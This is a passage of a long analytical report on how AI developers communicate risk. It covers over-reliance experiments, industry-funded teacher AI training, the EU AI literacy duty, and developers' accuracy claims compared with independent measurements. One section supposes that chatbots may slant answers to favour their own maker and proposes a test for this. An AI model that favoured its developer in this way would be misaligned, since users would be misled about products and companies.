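This evidence is weak. The sample was small and highly educated, and people who saw no disclaimer still rated the disclaimer's influence at 3.12 out of 5 on average, compared with 3.40 for those who saw one in bold, so the question evidently didn't measure what it was supposed to. Todkar also didn't test whether anyone acted on the passages or checked them. Some participants took the AI disclaimer as a sign of honesty, which fits the earlier experiments on warnings in advertisements but doesn't show how common the reaction is.

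*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) reports a better experiment, which measured how often people accepted a chatbot's wrong answers. It tested the content of the answers rather than standing notices. The researchers first watched 16 people use ChatGPT to answer factual and mathematical questions. When ChatGPT's first answer was wrong, participants ended up agreeing with it in 9 of 13 cases. They rated their confidence in those wrong answers at 6.15 out of 7, slightly higher than for the correct answers they agreed with.

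In the main experiment, 308 people each answered eight yes-or-no questions with the help of a fictional chatbot called Theta. The researchers chose questions that most people in a pilot study had got wrong. Half of Theta's answers were wrong, but participants didn't know this. Some answers came with an explanation, some with links to sources, some with both and some with neither.

| Feature of the answer | When Theta was right | When Theta was wrong |
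|---|---|---|
| Explanation | People relied on it more | People relied on it more |
| Links to sources | People relied on it more, though explanations had a larger effect | People relied on it less |
| Explanation that contradicted itself | Not tested | People relied on it less |

Explanations therefore helped people accept correct answers but also made mistakes more convincing. Links were more useful because they gave people a way to check. In the earlier study, participants reached the right answer despite ChatGPT's mistake 11 times, and in 7 of those cases they had looked at its sources. But links help only people who open them, and Kim and colleagues cited another experiment in which people rarely did.

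Participants answered trivia questions with nothing at stake, couldn't search the web and couldn't ask Theta follow-up questions. Someone worried about a lump might check an answer more carefully, or might be too anxious to question a reassuring one. The finding on contradictions also comes from only three of the twelve explanations that accompanied wrong answers.

Still, the results suggest that developers influence over-reliance more through how a chatbot answers than through the notice below its answers. Kim and colleagues think that chatbots explain themselves by default probably because people prefer longer answers, and developers train their models on people's preferences. A feature that pleases customers can therefore also lead them to trust mistakes. Two of the five researchers worked at Microsoft Research, so a developer's staff helped to establish a fact that is inconvenient for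 developers.

Developers could also mark the parts of an answer that are most likely to be wrong. Kim and colleagues reported that researchers had tried highlighting uncertain passages or having the chatbot express doubt in words in earlier experiments, and that only some versions helped. Such a warning at least shows people which sentence to check. It works only if the model tends to be uncertain where it is wrong, which a developer would have to test.

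### Asking a chatbot about its maker

People can also ask a chatbot how reliable it is, whether its developer has behaved responsibly, or whether a competitor's product would suit them better. The developer has a conflict of interest on all three questions and controls the training that shapes the answers. Those answers could favor the company even if nobody orders it, because staff may correct unfair criticism of their employer more readily than unfair criticism of a rival.

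A single candid answer is poor evidence of whether a chatbot favours its maker. A chatbot that admits it makes mistakes is only repeating the notice on the screen. A better test is to describe the same safety failure to the chatbot several times, changing only the company's name, and ask how serious it was. If the chatbot rates the failure 5 out of 10 when its own maker is responsible and 7 when a competitor is, the gap might reflect favouritism or real differences in the companies' records. Favouritism becomes the more likely explanation if chatbots from other developers rate the two companies equally.

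The same method would work for product recommendations, where money is more directly at stake. Microsoft's terms allow advertising in Copilot and purchases from outside merchants through it. A researcher could ask chatbots which laptop or AI subscription to buy and compare how often each one recommends something that earns its developer money.

The Nova AI case shows that users may not know which company made the chatbot they are questioning. ScaleUp sometimes mentioned only ChatGPT and Gemini, and at other times also mentioned Claude and DeepSeek. Someone using the app to compare AI companies couldn't allow for a chatbot's bias toward its maker without knowing who the maker was.

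### Informing users and protecting the company

A notice in the chat window can both inform users and protect the company, but it protects the company for longer. Users learn from it mainly the first time they read it, whereas the company can cite it after any accident, even if the user had stopped noticing it long before.

The terms of use mainly protect the company. In the Copilot terms, Microsoft made users "solely responsible" for any actions they ask the chatbot to take on their behalf. Its Services Agreement, as ConductAtlas recorded it on 30 September 2026, limits damages for a free service to $10. It also forbids people to use AI without appropriate human oversight for decisions that could affect someone's job, finances or legal position. That is sensible advice, but Microsoft has written it as a promise by the customer, so a small employer who lets the chatbot reject job applicants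 without that oversight has broken the contract.

The history of the entertainment clause also suggests that Microsoft didn't write it mainly to inform people. A warning meant to inform users should change when the product or its risks change, but Microsoft kept describing its product as entertainment after turning it from a search companion into a health assistant.

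## AI courses and literacy programmes paid for by AI companies

A course can cover much more than a notice below a chat box. An instructor can set exercises in spotting wrong answers, compare rival products and explain how the companies earn money. Developers now pay for a lot of AI teaching, especially for schoolteachers, who influence which products schools use and what children learn about them.

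In July 2025, the American Federation of Teachers (AFT), the second-largest teachers' union in the United States, announced a National Academy for AI Instruction with $23 million from three developers. Microsoft promised $12.5 million over five years. OpenAI promised $8 million in cash and $2 million in engineering support, computing and technical guidance. Anthropic promised $500,000 for the first year, according to CBS News. The AFT aims to train 400,000 educators in five years, about a tenth of the country's teachers, so the money comes to less than $60 per educator trained.

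The National Education Association, the largest American teachers' union, took a smaller grant of $325,000 from Microsoft to develop short online courses. Gecker (2025) reported in *Why OpenAI, Microsoft and Anthropic are funding millions in teacher training* that the union hoped to train at least 10,000 members in the first school year.

Developers often give away products along with the training. Microsoft's grant to the AFT is about 0.3% of a $4 billion initiative that also includes free AI tools for teachers and students. Google's $1 billion commitment to AI education and job training includes free access to its Gemini for Education platform for American high schools. OpenAI launched ChatGPT for Teachers in November 2025, and Anthropic announced Claude for Teachers in July 2026, according to Education Week (2026). Anthropic paired its product with AI Fluency, a course it developed with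 the non-profit Teach for America (eWeek's *Anthropic Launches Free ‘Claude for Teachers’ to Help US Educators*). It is therefore hard to tell from the headline sums how much a company spends on teaching people about risk, because they also cover the cost of winning customers.

The companies also learn from these programmes. The AFT promised "feedback cycles" to refine the tools using teachers' experience, and Route Fifty's *National AI training hub for educators to open* (2025) described a "wealth of information" for companies about adapting their products to classrooms. This feedback could make the products safer as well as easier to sell.

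### Who decides what teachers learn

Both unions insisted that educators, rather than the funders, design and lead the training. The unions own the materials, and the sessions include tools from several companies. Under terms like these, a company has no formal veto over an unflattering lesson. In May 2026 the AFT's president, Randi Weingarten, said that the companies had "kept their promises" to stay out of the curriculum (Sparks, 2026, *Teachers’ Union’s AI Plan Seeks ‘Big Tech Tax,’ Elementary Screen Bans*). Weingarten had negotiated the deal and had an interest in defending it, but she was calling for a tax on technology companies at the time, so she wasn't simply trying to please them.

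Funders can influence a programme even if they have no veto. The companies fund the academy voluntarily and can choose not to renew, whereas a legal settlement required tobacco companies to pay for the "truth" campaign. The academy also has ties to technology investors through Roy Bahat, an AFT member who runs the venture capital firm Bloomberg Beta. He first proposed the academy and was to join its board.

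Weingarten had sought OpenAI's support as well as Microsoft's so that trainers could use any company's tools. This makes it harder for one developer to turn the course into an advertisement, but all three funders still share an interest in teachers using AI. A course can compare five chatbots fairly and still give little attention to whether a task needs one.

### Inside two workshops

Gecker attended a three-hour AFT workshop in San Antonio in September 2025, with about 50 educators. The trainer began by saying that "AI, like it or not, is part of our world". The educators generated lesson plans with ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot and two tools made for schools, and watched AI grade classwork and turn lesson plans into podcasts. One teacher asked whether AI would replace teachers. Another left planning to make illustrated flashcards in English and Spanish. The union ran the session, but a caption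 to one of the news photographs called it "a Microsoft AI skilling event".

At a more advanced session in New York in March 2026, about 50 teachers learned to build agents (AI systems that carry out tasks with several steps, such as drafting letters to parents that follow school rules). In *Teachers Move Beyond AI Basics to More Sophisticated Instructional Uses*, Sparks (2026) reported that the academy relies on teachers to train other teachers, with limited support from developers. But the explanation of hallucination in her article comes from Seth Reznik, a team lead in Microsoft's training initiative, who said that teachers can make invented answers less likely by narrowing the information an agent draws on.

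That advice is useful, but it also presents the problem in the way most convenient for a developer, as something that better use of the product will reduce. A teacher who follows it still needs to know how often the agent makes things up and how to notice when it does. Neither Gecker nor Sparks describes an exercise in which teachers searched AI-written material for mistakes.

The New York teachers worried more about privacy. Those who taught disabled pupils had to describe a child's needs in enough detail to get useful help without revealing the child's identity, and they couldn't always tell which data a tool might use to identify someone. One of them, Jennifer Watters, had switched from ChatGPT to Claude over data privacy. OpenAI and Anthropic both fund the academy, so her concern about risk had led her to leave one funder's product for another's.

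Some risks come from using a tool successfully. Experts told Sparks that teachers who use an agent to write to parents in their own style could become less likely to remember important details about pupils. Advice on better prompts won't reduce that risk, because it remains even if the letters are excellent.

In the sessions that the two journalists described, "literacy" mostly meant getting good work out of the product. But two workshops can't represent a programme for 400,000 people, and journalists tend to choose lively scenes over discussions of data protection. Gecker noted that both unions' training covers safety and privacy as well as skills, and the academy's page on Share My Lesson, *National Academy for AI Instruction*, promises "honest guidance about the risks".

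### Measuring more than enrolment

The academy's page lists its budget and its target of 400,000 teachers but no results. A useful evaluation would have to measure whether people rely on a system when it is right and not when it is wrong (calibrated trust).

Suppose a teacher checks 20 quiz answers written by a chatbot, and five are wrong. Before the course she accepts all 20, so she makes the right decision 15 times. A course that only makes her nervous might lead her to reject eight answers more or less at random, say two wrong and six correct, and she would then make only 11 right decisions. If the course taught her where such errors occur, she might reject four wrong answers and one correct one, and make 18 right decisions.

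| | Wrong answers rejected | Right answers accepted | Right decisions out of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the course | 0 of 5 | 15 of 15 | 15 |
| After a course that adds only caution | 2 of 5 | 9 of 15 | 11 |
| After a course that teaches error-spotting | 4 of 5 | 14 of 15 | 18 |

Weingarten told Sparks that "the more someone uses [AI], the less fearful they are of using it". Losing that fear helps a teacher who overestimated the danger but harms one who had judged it correctly, and a survey of confidence would not show which had happened.

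The academy could run this test more easily than the opioid manufacturers could evaluate their training. Its credentials should give it a record of who finished each course. Because it can't train everyone at once, it could assign starting dates at random and compare teachers who had taken the course with those still waiting. It would also need to repeat the quiz some months later with newer models, because teachers who have learned to spot older models' errors may not recognise new ones.

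### The EU's literacy duty

Since 2 February 2025, Article 4 of the EU AI Act has required AI literacy of providers, which include developers, and of deployers, meaning organisations that use AI systems in their work. The Act defines literacy as the skills, knowledge and understanding that people need to deploy AI in an informed way and to be aware of its opportunities, risks and possible harms.

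In November 2025 the European Commission proposed replacing the duty with encouragement, as part of a package of amendments called the digital omnibus. According to the law firm Reed Smith, two EU data protection bodies strongly opposed this and argued that the Commission should promote literacy without removing companies' duties. Legislators settled on a weaker duty.

| Version of Article 4 | What companies have to do |
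|---|---|
| Original, from February 2025 | Take measures to ensure, "to their best extent", a sufficient level of literacy |
| Commission's proposal, November 2025 | Nothing compulsory |
| Law since 27 July 2026 | Take measures to support the development of literacy, without guaranteeing any particular level |

The change took effect on 27 July 2026, three days after the amendments were published (Lewis Silkin (2026)). White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* explains that legislators separated the AI amendments from the rest of the package, which they are still negotiating. In the recitals to *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), legislators cited the burden on smaller companies as a reason for relaxing the duty. They also wrote that literacy should be a priority "regardless of regulatory obligations and potential sanctions", which is an odd argument for weakening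 the obligation.

National authorities were due to start enforcing Article 4 on 2 August 2026 and can impose penalties, according to the Commission guidance quoted by 9am.works. The site also repeats a description of the amendment as changing a duty to achieve results into a duty to make an effort. This slightly exaggerates the change, because the original words "to their best extent" already took effort into account. But regulators can now ask mainly whether an employer took reasonable steps, whereas before they could ask whether its employees knew enough.

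*AI literacy*, guidance from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, advises companies to keep records of their training, since a lack of literacy may count as a breach of their duty of care if someone comes to harm. The regulator doesn't require standard courses or outside certificates and lets organisations choose the content. An employer could therefore send its staff on a free course from the developer that sold it the chatbot. Article 4 of the EU AI Act creates demand for such courses but does not address whether the people who write them have a conflict of interest.

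Article 4 also covers only staff and others who operate or use AI on an organisation's behalf. A hospital has to support the AI literacy of nurses who use a chatbot at work, and Microsoft has to do the same for its own employees. Microsoft has no duty under Article 4 to teach someone at home who asks Copilot about a blood test.

### Whether anyone else would pay

The strongest opposition to the teachers' academy came from within the AFT. In September 2025, its Los Angeles and San Francisco locals voted to oppose taking the money. Its California affiliate, CFT (2025), passed a resolution in October that called the funding a "massive conflict of interest". CFT argued that the money undermined members who were trying to keep untested AI tools out of classrooms and stop employers from using them to replace staff. It also barred its staff and officers from events sponsored by education technology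 companies, and asked the AFT to fully disclose to members its legal and financial arrangements with those companies.

AFT's *National Academy for AI Instruction FAQs* (2025) describes the partnerships as "strategic necessity, not blind trust". It argues that companies will shape AI in schools with or without teachers, and that the union can protect its members better by taking part. Route Fifty's *Will new AI academy help teachers or just improve tech's bottom line?* (2025) reported that Weingarten compared the academy to the centres where unions train carpenters and electricians, and where companies come to the union to set standards. The comparison is imperfect because a carpenters' union doesn't normally depend on tool manufacturers to fund its training on the dangers of their tools.

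Weingarten's main defence was financial. "There is no one else who is helping us with this," she told Gecker, adding that the union had approached the companies. This was a fair account of the choices in the United States, where the federal government was urging technology companies to pay for AI education, but it is less true elsewhere. Germany has a network of about 100 AI instructors who give smaller firms impartial support, and AI Campus' *EU AI Act* (2026) describes free courses from a provider that receives federal money for its work with universities.

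The academy seems to have needed AI developers' money more than their expertise. Its teachers already train their colleagues with limited help from developers, so a public body could probably have paid the same people to do much the same work. The AFT appears to agree, because in May 2026 it asked the federal government to develop teacher training independent of AI developers.

The funding also didn't stop the AFT from calling, in the same plan, for a ban on AI tools for elementary school pupils and on companion chatbots, which simulate human relationships, for anyone under 16. Delegates adopted the plan's main steps in July, including limits on students' use of AI, according to *The American Federation of Teachers Has Outlined its Latest Priorities* (Sparks, 2026). Critics who expected the funding to make the union promote classroom AI would probably not have predicted these demands, though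 nobody can know what it would have demanded without the money.

### Training people or changing the product

Critics also argue that literacy programmes make users responsible for faults that a company could fix. A course that teaches people to catch a chatbot's mistakes leaves that job to the user, much as industry-funded lessons on alcohol made children responsible for resisting it. Weingarten herself made a version of this argument in May, when she said that teachers, parents and school districts "cannot manage the tech juggernaut on our own".

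Users sometimes need both training and safer design. Because hallucinations persist, users would need to check important answers even if every company did its best. The objection is stronger where a company could remove the problem. The New York teachers couldn't control what a developer did with a pupil's data after they had typed it in, however well they understood privacy.

The AFT had asked companies for such changes, but got them much more slowly than it got money. Weingarten said in May 2026 that the funders were reluctant to accept the union's safety and privacy standards because they would have to change their products. Microsoft agreed to a version of the standards in September 2026, fourteen months after the academy's launch. AFT (2026) announced a binding agreement with Anthropic in November.

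The National Academy for AI Instruction's *AI Safety & Privacy Standard for Schools* (2026) forbids companies to train AI models on data from students or teachers, with a narrow exception for safety. Companies that sign must offer the same protections to any school district that requests them. According to Fortune (2026), Microsoft applied them from 1 November to every district it works with, whether or not the district asks. Microsoft's *AI Safety and Privacy Standard Fact Sheet* adds that providers need to communicate clearly about product changes, risks and controls. A district with such terms in its contract has a stronger claim to be told about a product's risks than a teacher who relies on a course.

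The agreement covers only products designed and marketed mainly for education. It does not cover a teacher's use of general-purpose chatbots to plan lessons, although the San Antonio workshop used several such chatbots. Common Dreams' *As Congress Fails to Take Action on AI* (2026) reported that the children's advocacy group Fairplay welcomed the Microsoft deal but said Congress and the states should have acted first.

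Under the agreement, the academy now also awards what it calls "a seal of excellence" to companies that meet its standard, and it can end a company's participation if the company fails to correct a serious breach. Using that power against Microsoft would mean acting against the company that promised more than half of the academy's original budget.

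## Developers' published figures compared with independent measurements

A teacher who wants to know how often a chatbot's quiz answers are wrong will probably find only first-party evaluations, which are tests that a developer runs or reports on its own product. For a few AI products, outsiders have measured nearly the same thing, so buyers can compare the two figures. The sepsis scores in this table use a scale from 0.5, which is no better than a coin toss, to 1, which is a perfect model.

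| Product and date of outside check | Developer's figure | Outside result | Main reason for the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epic's first sepsis model, 2021–2024 | 0.76 to 0.83 | 0.65 | Different hospitals and patients |
| Epic's second sepsis model, 2026 | 0.83 to 0.86 | 0.82 to 0.92 | No gap |
| Legal research tools, 2024 | "Hallucination-free" citations | Hallucinations 17% to 33% of the time | A promise narrower than what lawyers need |
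| Workado's detector of AI-written text, 2025 | 98% accurate | 53% on general text | Training on academic text only |
| Pieces' summaries for hospitals, 2024 | Under 1 critical error in 100,000 | "Likely inaccurate" | Not public |
| Tesla's driver assistance, 2026 | 10 times as far between crashes | About 3 times, before other corrections | Minor crashes counted on one side only |
| Waymo's driverless taxis, 2026 | 82% fewer injury crashes | 68% fewer crashes | Different distances and methods |

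### Epic's hospital models

Epic Systems supplies many American hospitals with electronic records and models that predict patient outcomes. One model predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection that needs early treatment. Epic reports how well its models work using the AUROC, the probability that a model gives a higher risk score to a patient who develops the condition than to one who doesn't.

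Epic's documentation, which only customers can open, gave the first sepsis model a score of 0.76 to 0.83. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026) pooled three outside studies of 922,754 patients and found a score of 0.65. One of the three, by Wong and colleagues at the University of Michigan in 2021, found 0.63. In that study, 66 of every 1,000 patients developed sepsis. At the alert setting the study examined, the model would have flagged about 22 of them, along with about 159 patients who didn't have sepsis.

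Patel and colleagues made the same comparison for four other Epic models:

| Model predicts | Epic's score | Pooled outside score |
|---|---|---|
| Deterioration on the ward | 0.80 | 0.79 |
| Unplanned readmission | 0.73 | 0.70 |
| Death within a set period | 0.89 | 0.76 |
| Missed appointments | 0.77 | 0.62 |

Epic's figure for deterioration was accurate. Patel and colleagues suggested several ordinary reasons for the gaps in other figures. For example, a model can fit the hospitals that supplied its training data too closely, or become less accurate as medical practice changes. Another possible reason is that the first sepsis model used antibiotic orders as an input. Doctors often prescribe antibiotics because they already suspect an infection, so the model could score well by detecting their suspicion rather than the disease.

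The first sepsis model's scores varied too much between hospitals for any single figure to be right for all of them. It scored between 0.54 and 0.72 in one group of nine hospitals, and *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* cites outside results from 0.47 to 0.83. A hospital that read Epic's range as a forecast for its own patients would usually have expected too high a score.

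Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022 and reported scores of 0.83 to 0.86. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it at four health systems and found scores of 0.82 to 0.92. These results supported Epic's figures, but those figures left out much of what a nurse would want to know, including how many flagged patients actually have sepsis. With the model set to catch 60% of sepsis cases, only 13% to 26% of the patients it flagged had the condition.

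The 60% figure leaves out patients who developed sepsis in the first hour without a blood count. The researchers excluded them because Epic recommended ignoring scores from that hour if a patient had no blood count yet. These patients were 30% of all sepsis cases at the University of Michigan, so the model caught 60% of the remaining 70%, or about 42% of the total.

### Accuracy claims in law, text detection and medical summaries

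Legal publishers made bolder promises than Epic. In 2023 LexisNexis guaranteed "hallucination-free" legal citations, and Thomson Reuters wrote of avoiding hallucinations. *Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh and Surani, 2024) found that the two companies' research tools hallucinated between 17% and 33% of the time, though less often than GPT-4. LexisNexis's guarantee was about citations, but lawyers need the whole answer to be right, and an answer can cite a real case that doesn't support its claim.

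American authorities have acted against two smaller firms over accuracy figures. One of them, Workado, sold a tool to distinguish AI-written text from human writing. It claimed more than 98% accuracy "across all types of text" from programs such as ChatGPT, according to the Federal Register (2025). In April 2025 the FTC alleged that independent testing had found 53% accuracy on general-purpose content, which is little better than guessing if half the texts are human. The FTC also alleged that Workado had trained the model only to classify academic writing, although it advertised training on blog posts and Wikipedia entries.

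The final order, which the FTC approved that August, bars Workado from advertising the accuracy of such products unless it has reliable evidence. The order puts the burden of proof on the company, but it came only after customers had bought the product and someone had tested it.

Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company, sold hospitals software that summarises patients' records. It advertised a "critical hallucination" rate below 0.001% and a "severe" rate below 1 in 100,000, which is the same number. The Texas attorney general's office concluded that these figures were "likely inaccurate", according to Fierce Healthcare's *Texas attorney general, Pieces Technologies settle allegations of inaccurate generative AI advertising*. Pieces denied wrongdoing and paid no fine. The settlement, announced on 18 September 2024, specifies what the company must disclose (WilmerHale's *Texas Attorney General’s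 Office Reaches Settlement with AI Company Over Deceptive Claims* (2024)).

The attorney general's announcement did not give a corrected rate, so nobody can say how far off Pieces' figure was. But a claim that precise would be hard for anyone to prove. To show with 95% confidence that the rate was below 1 in 100,000, someone would have to check about 300,000 summaries and find no critical errors.

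### Tesla's miles between crashes

From 2018, Tesla published the average distance its cars travelled between crashes. Its figures for the first quarter of 2021 work out to 23.9 crashes per 100 million miles with Autopilot on. The rate was 48.8 with Autopilot off and other safety features on, such as automatic emergency braking, so Autopilot seemed to halve the risk.

However, people used Autopilot mostly on freeways, where cars crash less per mile whether or not software is steering. Goodall (2023), in *Normalizing Crash Risk of Partially Automated Vehicles under Sparse Data*, estimated what the crash rates would have been on the same mix of roads. He took the mix for Teslas from a Massachusetts Institute of Technology study of instrumented cars, and the national figures from a study that recorded 3,500 drivers.

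| | Freeway miles | Other miles |
|---|---|---|
| Teslas with Autopilot on | 93% | 7% |
| Teslas with Autopilot off | 30% | 70% |
| National study | 28% | 72% |

In the national study, drivers crashed 2.01 times as often per mile on other roads as on freeways. Goodall assumed that the same ratio held for Teslas. If *f* is the crash rate with Autopilot on freeways, then:

0.93*f* + 0.07 × 2.01*f* = 23.9, so *f* = 22.3

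The rate on other roads is 2.01 × 22.3 = 44.9. Applying the national mix of roads gives:

0.28 × 22.3 + 0.72 × 44.9 = 38.6

The same steps raise the rate with Autopilot off only slightly, from 48.8 to 49.5, because those drivers already used a fairly typical mix of roads.

| | Autopilot on | Autopilot off | Reduction with Autopilot |
|---|---|---|---|
| First quarter of 2021, Tesla's figures | 23.9 | 48.8 | 51% |
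| First quarter of 2021, adjusted | 38.6 | 49.5 | 22% |
| Average of 11 quarters, Tesla's figures | | | 43% |
| Average of 11 quarters, adjusted | | | 10% |

In two of the eleven quarters, the adjusted rate was higher with Autopilot on than with it off.

Tesla owners also tend to be at safer driving ages than other drivers. In a survey of owners, only 0.7% were aged 16 to 24, compared with 12% of licensed drivers, and that age group crashes about twice as often as average. Multiplying each age group's relative crash rate by its share and adding the results gives 0.92 for Tesla owners and 1.02 for all licensed drivers. Drivers of typical ages would therefore have crashed about 11% more often (1.02 ÷ 0.92 ≈ 1.11), and the adjusted rates become roughly 43 and 55.

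The age adjustment raises both rates equally, so it doesn't affect the comparison between Autopilot on and off, but it does affect Tesla's comparison of its cars with the average American car. Goodall couldn't fully correct that second comparison because Tesla hadn't precisely defined what it counted as a crash.

His 10% doesn't measure Autopilot's benefit either. The MIT data came from 25 Teslas driven mostly around Boston before Tesla began publishing its reports. Drivers also tend to switch Autopilot off before changing lanes or leaving a freeway, when the risk is higher, so some of the remaining advantage may come from easier driving. But the calculation still shows that the choice of roads could account for most of the difference.

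Goodall (2023), in *A Note on Tesla's Revised Safety Report Crash Rates*, found that in January 2023 Tesla merged its two categories of driving without Autopilot and revised past quarters. For the first quarter of 2021, the original crash rates without Autopilot were 48.8 with active safety features and 102.2 without them. The new combined rate was 101.6, while the Autopilot rate fell to 21.6. The original figures had shown a twofold advantage for Autopilot over driving with only the safety features on, while the revised figures showed a nearly fivefold advantage over all driving without Autopilot.

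A combined rate so close to 102.2 implies that Teslas without Autopilot almost always ran without safety features. That is hard to believe, because their automatic emergency braking turns on at the start of every drive. Goodall considered several explanations, including different definitions and missing data, but couldn't choose between them without more information from Tesla.

### From Autopilot to "10 times safer"

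In July 2025, Tesla's chief financial officer, Vaibhav Taneja, told investors that "a car on FSD [Full Self-Driving] being 10x safer" would drive sales. A Reuters investigation republished by Carrier Management (2026) found that Tesla had counted its own cars' crashes only if an airbag went off, then compared them with all American crashes in which a vehicle was towed. Many crashes that lead to a tow are not severe enough to trigger an airbag.

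The federal data also included airbag crashes. Marco Benedetti, a researcher at the University of Michigan, used these for both Teslas and the comparison vehicles, and found that Teslas with FSD or Autopilot on travelled about three times as far between crashes, rather than ten times. He didn't conclude that they were three times safer, because the comparison still had other problems. Teslas are 4.1 years old on average, compared with 12.8 for American vehicles, and newer cars of most makes have better safety features. Tesla also leaves out crashes that happen more than five seconds after the driver switches the software off, whereas federal reporting rules use 30 seconds.

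Tesla revised its method in November 2025 and now claims about seven times as many miles between major collisions with FSD on. *New Tesla FSD safety data* (Koopman, 2025) used Tesla's own highway figures to show how much the ratio depends on the baseline. Cars with FSD on travelled 8.9 million miles per major collision and the average American car 1.5 million, a ratio of 5.9. Teslas with FSD off but active safety features on travelled about 5 million, which reduces the ratio to 1.8. A Tesla owner deciding whether to switch FSD on needs the second comparison. Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, thought the data too flawed to show whether FSD makes driving safer or more dangerous.

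These statistics are also a form of risk education, because they may affect how closely drivers watch the road. At a shareholder meeting in November 2025, Musk showed a chart claiming 85% fewer crashes and said that Tesla was almost comfortable "allowing people to text and drive". Tesla still told drivers on its website to supervise the car.

Tesla gave Swedish and Dutch regulators similar statistics when it sought approval for FSD, according to *Tesla gave European regulators misleading self-driving safety data* (Stan, 2026). In the United States, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) requires carmakers to report certain crashes but not how far their cars have driven, so nobody can calculate a crash rate from its data. In a letter published by Senator Markey's office (2026), two senators asked NHTSA to collect mileage and complained that Tesla is the only company that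 routinely redacts details of its crashes.

NHTSA referred Reuters' questions about Tesla's safety claims to the FTC, which declined to comment. As of May 2026, the FTC had taken no enforcement action against Tesla, although it had acted against Workado over a tool that people don't rely on for their physical safety.

### Waymo's checkable figures

Waymo, the driverless taxi company owned by Alphabet, has at least as much to gain as Tesla from looking safe, but it publishes figures that outsiders can examine. It compares its crash rates with those of human drivers in the same cities, adjusting for the kinds of roads its cars use and matching the types of crash. It also submits its studies to peer-reviewed journals. According to Waymo, one of these studies covered 56.7 million miles and 11 types of crash, and found 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians than human drivers would have had.

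By the end of June 2026, Waymo's analysis covered more than 270 million miles in five metropolitan areas. Waymo reported 841 fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had, a reduction of 82%. That works out to about 1,026 expected crashes and 185 actual ones.

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by insurers, published its own comparison in July 2026. Over roughly 50 million miles, it found 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers, making Waymo's rate 68% lower (TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026)). The difference varied by city, from 76% in Phoenix and 71% in Los Angeles to 35% in San Francisco (ABC7 San Francisco's *Study finds lower crash rate for Waymo vehicles in San Francisco* (2026)). Carscoops' *Waymo Crashes 68% Less Than Humans, Then You Reach Austin* (2026) singled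 out Austin as an exception to the good results.

The IIHS result supports Waymo's main claim but does not confirm the exact figure. A passenger in San Francisco would learn more from the local figure of 35% than from either overall percentage. *IIHS Says Waymo Data Point to Lower Crash Rates in Limited Deployments* (Washington, 2026) reports that the insurers' trade association asked for claims data on causes, severity and repair costs to supplement crash counts.

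Waymo's openness may reflect its incentives rather than greater honesty than Tesla's, since a company with good results gains by making them easy to check, as the theory of unravelling predicts. Waymo's results are also easier to measure because no human driver shares the work, whereas Tesla would have to separate the effect of FSD from the effect of the person supervising it. That difficulty is a reason for Tesla to release more data.

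Even Waymo has only limited evidence about deaths because they are rare. Goodall cites an estimate that 100 cars would have to drive continuously for 12.5 years to show that their rate of fatal crashes was no worse than average. At 25 miles an hour, that is about 274 million miles, roughly the distance Waymo had covered.

### How an accurate number can mislead

A percentage can mislead because of its baseline, as with Tesla, or because of the training data, as with Workado. A developer can also change the result by choosing what to count as one prediction. At the University of Michigan, Epic's second sepsis model scored 0.82 when researchers evaluated it once per hospital visit. It scored 0.75 when they evaluated every score it produced, checking whether sepsis followed within four hours. To plan staffing, a hospital needs to know which method produced the figure it is reading.

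The published figure may also describe a different version from the one in use. Epic reported in August 2025 that 95 healthcare organisations were using its second sepsis model and more than 100 were still using the first. The published scores of 0.83 to 0.86 are correct for the second model, but a manager whose hospital still uses the first could mistakenly apply them to it. Chatbot users can make the same mistake when a developer tests its strongest model and gives free users a smaller one.

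A general AI model's published score also depends on the effort put into each answer. Suppose a model solves a certain kind of problem 60% of the time, and each attempt is independent. If the developer allows four attempts and counts the problem as solved when any of them succeeds, the model fails only when all four attempts fail, which happens about 2.6% of the time (0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4). The developer can then report a success rate of 97%, while someone who asks once will still get a wrong answer 40% of the time. Careful prompts written by the developer's engineers could widen the gap.

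A developer that discloses the baseline, the version and the number of attempts lets readers correct for them.

### Evidence from drug trials

Medicine offers broader evidence, because researchers there can compare thousands of studies with different funders. In 2017 Lundh and colleagues reviewed this evidence for Cochrane, an organisation that summarises medical research. According to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*, their review combined 75 studies covering more than 8,000 trials and found, much as earlier reviews had, that company-funded trials are more likely to favour the company's product.

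A newer analysis, *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022*, examined 409 trials with at least some industry funding. The results favoured the sponsor in 92% of the trials that companies funded alone and 80% of those with mixed funding, so the companies' own trials were favourable about 15% more often. The analysis reports this as an odds ratio of 2.9, which is correct but can easily be misread as almost three times as many favourable trials.

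Part of the difference may have innocent causes. Companies have little reason to pay for large trials of drugs they expect to fail, and doctors may cite successful trials more often, which would make favourable results common among the most cited trials. But a sponsor can also make a favourable result more likely without reporting anything false, for example by comparing its drug with a weak alternative.

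Trials with openly available methods still mostly favoured the sponsor. The full protocol, which sets out how a trial will run, was available for 359 of the 409 trials. Of those, 90% favoured the sponsor, compared with 84% of the rest, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Only five trials made their data available.

### Why these cases give no average error

The first table does not show whether developers usually exaggerate, or by how much, because the claims in it are not a representative sample. Regulators investigate claims that look doubtful, and researchers are more likely to test a promise of "hallucination-free" citations than a modest one, so accurate figures for unremarkable products go unchecked.

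Epic's models are a somewhat fairer sample, because Patel and colleagues searched for every published outside study rather than picking the worst results. Hospitals may still have chosen to study models they already distrusted. But they may also be less likely to publish disappointing results, which would make the pooled scores higher than the true ones.

*Evaluation Cards* found that usually only one party has reported a result for a given model and test, so for general chatbots there is often nothing to compare. To estimate how far developers' figures can be trusted on average, researchers would have to list the claims before knowing which were doubtful, then test a random sample of them on the versions customers use. The list could be every accuracy figure on the launch pages of a year's new models.

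## Company warnings of extreme danger and what the public believes

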